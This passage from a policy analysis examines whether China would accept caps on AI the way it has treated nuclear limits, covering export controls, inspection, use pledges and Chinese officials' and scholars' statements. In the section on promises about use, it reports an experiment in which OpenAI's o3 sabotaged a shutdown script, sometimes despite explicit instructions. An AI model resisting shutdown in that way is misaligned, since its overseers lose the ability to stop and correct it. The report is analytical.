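There is also no accepted AI equivalent of retaliation. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, countries would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that countries would have to see how far their rivals had got, and that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. A country with a small nuclear force can deter an attack without knowing much about its enemy's laboratories.

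China's missiles could still deter a country with much better AI, so China may already have enough for deterrence. This would change if AI helped the United States find China's mobile missiles. A limit on American military AI could then protect China's deterrent, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once did. China would want that limit for the same reasons it objects to missile defence, and the limit would not require a ceiling on all chips.

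### What a cap would cost the economy

A government can give up warheads without making its people poorer, but AI chips have many civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign and help design a protein. A limit strict enough to matter militarily would also restrict ordinary businesses.

This makes Zhao's point about second-tier status more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. China could be safe from attack with far fewer warheads than the United States, but a permanent 7 to 1 disadvantage in compute might leave it with slower growth and less competitive companies for decades. McGuire says AI is quickly becoming the largest driver of the world economy. If that is even partly true, any Chinese government would find it hard to call a fixed number of chips the "minimum level" it requires.

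American leaders would find a low ceiling at least as hard to accept. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. To get down to China's level, the United States would have to make private owners switch off millions of chips. Kissinger and Allison list this as one of the main differences from the nuclear age, when governments led the development of the weapons and could decide how many to give up.

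Bans on particular capabilities would cost much less. Few businesses need a model that can help make a pathogen, although vaccine researchers and security companies need some closely related capabilities. The economic objection therefore applies mainly to limits on chips and training runs, which restrict useful and dangerous work alike.

### Export controls already limit one side

China could keep building nuclear weapons after it refused a nuclear freeze. Refusing a freeze on chips would not leave it as free, because the United States already restricts which chips it can buy. These export controls limit Chinese AI without China's agreement, and Washington can tighten or loosen them when it likes.

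In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026) estimated that the new rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. That many would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

In November 2026 the department restricted chip rentals. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of the compute it can use for its most advanced models. ChinaTalk is not sure the department will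 enforce the rule.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

Because of its export controls, the United States has something to offer in AI talks that it never had in nuclear ones. If an agreement set a ceiling above China's present chip supply and let China buy American chips up to that level, China could be better off than it is now. Chinese officials brought up export controls at the first official AI talks in 2024. McGuire opposes any such exchange and wants export controls kept out of the dialogue.

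The controls also make Chinese suspicion easier to understand. In 1963 China accused three nuclear powers of proposing a rule that would stop it from catching up. McGuire openly wants to increase the American lead as much as possible before negotiating, and Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI technology to China and its allies "as broadly as possible". None of them speaks for the American government, but a Chinese strategist who thinks American safety proposals are meant to hold China back could cite them as evidence.

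### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

The main Chinese objection to nuclear inspection is much weaker for AI. Information from inspections of a missile base might help an enemy destroy the weapons China needs for retaliation. A large data centre is not a retaliatory force. It also cannot be moved and hidden, and its size and electricity supply make it fairly easy to find.

The worry about inspecting data centres is mostly about theft. The Economist reports that some people in China fear that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology. In the same article, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says that information about a model's safety is hard to separate from information useful for building one. Nuclear inspection endangers the weaker country more, but in AI the leader has more secrets to lose, so American companies might object most strongly.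 Both countries could use the same safety tests and keep the results to themselves, although neither could then check that the other had acted on its results.

Secrecy could still appeal to China for other reasons. CSIS expects it to hide its weaknesses and successes, perhaps by placing data centres beside aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would attract little attention. The United States might then learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. CSIS is predicting what a Chinese planner might do, and gives no example of a hidden data centre. Such secrecy would resemble China's old "quantitative ambiguity" about its missiles, but its purpose would be to avoid provoking the United States before China was ready.

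Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not verify a limit on AI at all. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their paper, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them. Their argument is fairly good for capabilities, which can change with no visible change in equipment, but too strong for chips. Kissinger and Allison contrasted countable nuclear weapons with AI, whose essence they called conceptual, but chips are physical objects too. 何 explains that Epoch AI can track them through customs records because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A negotiator would need something better than these records, because they will reveal less as China makes more of its own chips, and Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling is more than five times its lowest.

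### Promises about use

China's preferred kind of nuclear agreement, a promise about use, has a partial counterpart in AI. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the no-first-use pledge, this restricts conduct without limiting what either country may own, and neither side can check whether the other complies. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but doubts it can serve as a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

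The two governments could also promise not to be the first to use AI to attack each other's power grids or the systems that control nuclear weapons. It would be hard to know who had broken the promise, because the origin of a cyberattack is often unclear, while a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic said its model had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign against about thirty targets, and that roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers used an American company's service, so the company could study what they had done. If they had run a model on their own computers, there would have been no such record.

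No first use has no clear equivalent for AI capability. The closest would be a promise not to be the first to build a system above a certain level. If everyone kept that promise, nobody would build such a system, so it would be a cap. China would also give up little by making the promise while it was behind, since American companies would reach the forbidden level first. American officials already complain that a no-first-use agreement would restrict mostly the United States, and they could say the same about this promise.

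A promise about use is also enough only if a dangerous thing does no harm until somebody decides to use it. This is broadly true of a warhead in storage but may not be true of an advanced AI system, because a model might escape human control, which is one of the dangers that worries both governments' advisers. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. These were artificial tests of a model that is now old, and they do not show that it could have escaped. But if a later system could do serious damage while its developers were still testing it, a promise about how governments would use it would not prevent that damage.

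## What Chinese officials and scholars say about limiting AI

Chinese officials talk often about AI safety but rarely about capping what AI systems can do. None of the officials and scholars in this section bases a view of AI caps on minimum deterrence or the no-first-use pledge, though several draw on nuclear history for other purposes. The prediction that China would treat an AI cap as it has treated nuclear ceilings comes mainly from analysts working abroad, such as McGuire and Tong Zhao.

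### The official position

In a short section on military AI in its arms control white paper of November 2025, China's State Council Information Office says that people must take ultimate responsibility for the use of weapons and that all relevant weapons systems must stay under human control. The government wants countries to agree on an international framework for military AI, based on broad consensus and worked out mainly through the United Nations. It also wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that every country can develop and use technology for peaceful purposes. The paper doesn't name a country, but the phrase obviously refers to American export controls.

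The government neither proposes nor rejects a limit on chips, training runs or capabilities in this section. It says in a single sentence that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that it will develop military AI in line with global trends in warfare, its security requirements and its practical defence needs. These needs grow when other armies improve, much as Deng Xiaoping said China would have more nuclear weapons if others had more. The government describes its nuclear forces as the minimum it requires, but it makes no such claim about military AI.

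Chinese officials are willing to propose binding bans in new fields. In the same chapter, the government notes that China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space in 2008 and updated it in 2014. It says a legally binding agreement is the fundamental solution to an arms race there. For AI, it asks only for a "governance framework". One likely reason is that China wants AI for its own economy and armed forces, so a strict limit would hurt it much more than a ban on weapons in orbit.

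Other officials have used stronger language. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that advocates halting the development of the most advanced AI and so had good reason to look for the most restrictive statements by Chinese officials. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must regulate AI's development and stop it from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He also said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and called for robust rules.

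Zhang came closest to endorsing a halt, but being able to stop an AI system in an emergency is different from agreeing not to build it. Neither he nor Ding suggested a maximum capability or amount of compute. If a senior Chinese official had publicly asked for a pause by April 2026, MIRI would probably have quoted it in its memo. The lack of such a quote is only indirect evidence that none did, since the memo is three pages long and does not cover what diplomats say in private.

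The Communist Party has also discussed the danger in documents meant for its own officials. MIRI cites a report in The Economist that in July 2024 the party's central committee listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring of AI safety. These instructions are better evidence of concern than speeches at Davos, but they do not show that the party would accept a foreign limit on Chinese AI.

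### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that the talks covered the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of concern to both countries. According to American accounts, the Chinese side also raised the export controls on chips. If so, Chinese officials connected AI safety with access to computing power from the start.

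In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun calls this a clear red line, but it still allows AI to analyse satellite images, identify incoming missiles and recommend a response. If a system wrongly reported fifty incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to decide believed it, the resulting decision would not break the agreement, because a human would still have made it.

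In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian, a security specialist at Peking University, says that AI can enter nuclear decisions at many points, so controlling the launch button is only part of the problem. Sun, however, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and says China and the United States should also consider its benefits. He would rather extend the 2024 principle to Britain, France and Russia, and later to other strategic weapons. He leaves the definition and scope of such red lines for further discussion, perhaps among experts outside government.

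After a meeting in Busan in 2025, China and the United States said they would continue to cooperate on AI. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new government dialogue. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials supported the talks partly for the insight the talks could give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument will not have reassured people in China who suspect that safety talks are a way to obtain Chinese technology.

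Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At Xi's summit with Trump in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In its response, China emphasised progress in AI more than restraint (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

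Describing the agenda in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that they were also setting up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In the same speech, Bessent said that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The measures he listed all concerned conduct or information, so a government could adopt them all and still build the largest model it could afford.

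The United States issued new limits on chip rentals three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Chinese government was asking for cooperation on safety while opposing the one limit on computing power that already applied to it.

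American accounts of the meeting go further. Bessent said on 20 November that Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he was right, the leaders extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to the whole military. But "involved" is a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would meet it. A less reliable report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, which they would have to do before they could negotiate a cap on it.

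In Shenzhen, it was Trump who opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government proposed a cap in any of these accounts, so Chinese officials did not have to accept or refuse one. Their silence may show only that nobody has asked them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, with their disputes over chips unresolved.

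### The military AI declaration

Earlier in 2026, China declined to sign a declaration at a summit on the responsible military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain. The declaration had little to do with how much AI a country may own. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed, and the United States also refused. Li Chijiang, who defended China's nuclear policy at the United Nations that October, led the Chinese delegation.

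Li supported many of the ideas one would expect in such a declaration. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he told the summit that weapons must stay under human control and that armies using AI must obey international humanitarian law. He urged countries to abandon their obsession with absolute military advantage, a complaint China also makes about missile defence. He also promised that China would be open about its policy, much as Chinese officials present the no-first-use pledge as a form of nuclear openness. The foreign ministry's account of his remarks, as Geopolitechs reproduces it, gives no reason for China's refusal to sign.

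Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested some reasons. He wrote that the declaration used vague terms and included no way to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology early. In his view, China feared the declaration would entrench Western dominance. He added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to continue. His explanation closely resembles the Chinese government's 1963 complaint about the test ban treaty, but Jin was giving his own interpretation and did not mention nuclear weapons.

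Jin says the United States refused to sign because rules might erode its lead, while China refused because the rules might preserve that lead. A weakness in this explanation is that a single vague text could hardly do both, although each government might fear the outcome that is worse for it. Jin also says both countries refused because neither could check whether the other was obeying and because the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules.

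The refusal also shows that China's support for behavioural rules has limits. Chinese officials want such rules for AI but prefer to negotiate them at the United Nations. China has also stayed out of the international code on missile launches. It may therefore have cared as much about who wrote the declaration as about its content.

### Scholars who reject the nuclear comparison

Soon after the Geneva talks, Zheng Yongnian, a well-known Chinese political scientist, discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*. He recalled Henry Kissinger's view that AI could lead China and the United States to negotiate, as nuclear weapons had once led the superpowers to do. Zheng accepted that AI might be even more disruptive than nuclear weapons, but he hoped the new talks would not repeat the nuclear negotiations, which in his view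 had produced only a cautious "cold peace".

He objected that nuclear weapons mostly serve to deter, whereas people use AI every day. He also said AI spreads so easily that neither country can completely shut out the other's products. These objections have little to do with China being weaker. He compared AI to a car that needs both an engine and brakes, and thought America had built the better engine and China the better brakes. He wanted the United States to learn from Chinese regulation and China to learn from how America promotes AI. A cap on capability would slow the progress he wants China to make.

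Su and Jia (2025) make the fullest argument against comparing AI to nuclear technology, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). Su Ruolin and Jia Kai teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and their article appeared in a Peking University journal. They say that scientists developed nuclear technology in secret, tightly controlled laboratories, while AI has depended heavily on open research and software. Nuclear technology also has a fairly limited set of uses, but nobody can list all the uses of AI in advance.

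Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, because a government can hide a bomb. With AI, regulators and developers may both be unable to predict what will go wrong, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance". They conclude that strict central control, which suits nuclear materials, would be a poor fit for AI and could widen the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not.

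Su and Jia warn that treating AI like nuclear technology could remind governments of how the NPT restricted countries that came late to nuclear testing. Governments might then hurry to develop AI before similar rules took shape. Su and Jia are writing about countries in general, and do not say that China would refuse a cap or cite China's nuclear doctrine. Still, their warning is the clearest link in these Chinese writings between nuclear inequality and a reason to avoid limits on AI.

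Su and Jia argue that governments could control uranium and plutonium because these materials are scarce, whereas AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which are harder to restrict. This argument is weaker than it looks, because advanced chips are also scarce, and Su and Jia acknowledge that the rise of large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. They also recommend that regulators focus on the components that allow AI to spread rather than on finished systems. Governments could use that principle to justify limits on chips, although Su and Jia strongly oppose American export controls and do not propose an alternative.

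Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives another reason why a cap on frontier models might fit poorly with Chinese policy. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, he notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence. He says American policy centres on ever more capable models, while Chinese policy centres on spreading AI through industry and public services. Networks of computing centres are an important part of the Chinese approach. If he is right, Chinese planners might find a ban on superintelligence easier to accept than a ceiling on total compute, which would affect factories and hospitals as well as laboratories.

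### No first use and military AI

Some Chinese scholars apply the no-first-use doctrine to AI, but they use it to argue for safer nuclear policies. One of them, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, reports a view among Chinese experts that no first use would simplify nuclear command systems and relieve the pressure to decide quickly (*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, 2025). A government that will only retaliate, and trusts that enough of its weapons will survive, can wait to confirm that an attack is real, so it has less need for AI that promises a decision within minutes.

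The argument depends on weapons surviving, and AI may make that less certain. Qi warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the stronger country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

Qi recommends no-first-use commitments, including a mutual one, rather than limits on the AI used to find missiles, even though a promise would not make the missiles hard to find again. He also says that neither country is likely to make concessions on its advantage in military AI. He is more candid about this than the government, which denies taking part in any AI arms race. Qi repeats that denial but says that neither side wants to look weak, so each responds to the other's new systems by investing more.

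Jiang comes closer to proposing arms control for particular systems. He wants China and the United States to promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, for example by corrupting its data. He also suggests banning nuclear weapons from unmanned vehicles, first in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and perhaps eventually through a global treaty. Like the weapons treaties China joined in the 1990s, such a ban would forbid the same thing to everyone and set no quotas. It would not restrict the computing power or general ability of AI. Jiang admits that his proposals fall far short of verifiable assurances.

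These scholars often take their nuclear model from the superpowers' crisis management rather than from China's own doctrine. Qi cites American and Soviet hotlines as a precedent for an AI incident channel. He would have each government report when an incident happened, what was affected and how sure the government was of the source, without trying to assign blame. Dong Ting, another contributor to the report by Xiao and colleagues, recalls that one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. She wants officials to have a few hours to check a suspicious video before they respond to it in public. These scholars value hotlines more than Chinese nuclear policy usually has.

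### How much restraint do scholars want?

In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview from August, Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong says that training data, advanced chips, military uses and the core capabilities of models are unlikely to become main areas of U.S.-China cooperation soon. Most proposals for an AI cap would restrict one of these.

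Cai is more hopeful about shared testing methods. The two countries could agree on how to tell whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or whether an AI agent departs from its instructions. Negotiators would need tests like these before they could ban a dangerous capability, because they would have to agree on how to recognise it. Cai does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The two countries could also promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.

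Cai also argues that American chip controls have not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She points to the attention the Chinese model Kimi K3 received in the United States, though she notes that its developers admit it still trails the best American systems. Someone who believes China is catching up despite restrictions has little reason to want a freeze.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and spoke of existential risks. According to MIRI, Zeng, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan help lead China's AI safety institute.

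Their positions make it harder to claim that the Chinese government ignores such concerns. But Zeng signed the letter as an individual, two years before the institute began work, and his signature does not commit the government. The pause would also have been easy for China to accept. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was American, so Chinese developers could have used the time to catch up. Zeng cited the danger to humanity, and nothing suggests that he wanted to help Chinese companies. But support for that pause is weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit at a level it had already reached.

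Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, holds a more common position among the scholars here. Her essay in the report by Xiao and colleagues calls for cooperation on cyberattacks and biological risks, joint discussion of safety testing, and channels for reporting major incidents. She has also written about the existential risks of AI. Her centre and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, so she knows American concerns well. She does not propose a cap, and she asks Washington to stop treating every part of AI policy as a way to contain China.

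### Comparison with the nuclear record

The table compares China's public positions on nuclear weapons and AI.

| Subject | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of use | Promises no first use and asks others to do the same | Wants AI and weapons under human control |
| Forum | Prefers talks among many countries and avoids three-way reductions talks | Prefers the United Nations but also talks directly with the United States |
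| Access to technology | Defends peaceful nuclear uses | Opposes export controls and other barriers |
| Limits on quantity or capability | Refuses them "at this stage" and wants deep American and Russian cuts first | Proposes none and has set no public conditions for accepting one |

The preference for rules of use and the demand for access are similar in both fields. China first submitted a resolution on peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly in 2021, asking countries to remove undue restrictions on developing countries. According to China's State Council Information Office, the Assembly later adopted it twice more by an overwhelming majority. China wants to buy more chips, so it has an obvious interest in presenting access as a right of developing countries, but many of those countries want access too.

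China is more willing to talk to the United States about AI than about nuclear weapons. It declined to continue the nuclear consultations of 2023, but it has agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Chinese officials may see less danger in discussing how to test a model than in discussing where their missiles are. They may also hope the talks will lead to better access to chips. The dialogue is new, and it is not yet clear whether it would continue after a large American arms sale to Taiwan.

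The fourth row gives some reason to doubt Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants international limits on AI in order to slow down the United States. If Chinese officials wanted this, they could repeat their nuclear proposal of 1982 and ask the country with the most computing power to make the first cuts. None of the public statements here makes this demand. Officials ask instead for China to get more technology. They might still make the demand in private, or save it until an American president is willing to negotiate.

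Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compares China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and finds growing ambition to shape the rules in new fields such as AI. She expects China to resist any framework that caps its nuclear forces, and thinks it presents itself as responsible without accepting symmetric constraints. Her inference fits the white papers well, but her prediction about nuclear caps extends to AI only if Chinese leaders see AI and nuclear weapons in the same way. Su and Jia explicitly reject that comparison, and Zheng rejects it more gently.

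MIRI reads much the same public record more hopefully, as showing that China is consistently willing to take part in governing AI worldwide. Chinese officials have indeed repeatedly asked for international rules, and in Shenzhen Xi called for coordination on AI safety when Trump was speaking against global regulation. But a government can want rules for testing, incidents and human control without wanting a ceiling on AI, and MIRI needs evidence that China wants a ceiling before it can show that China would join a halt.

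Chinese officials have said little about how inspectors might check an AI limit, but China has accepted inspections outside the nuclear field. By the end of 2024, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's State Council Information Office says China has received more inspections than any other member of the convention, and presents this as an achievement. The government has not connected these inspections to AI, but they are a more relevant precedent than its refusal to admit nuclear inspectors, because a data centre has more in common with a chemical plant than with a missile base.
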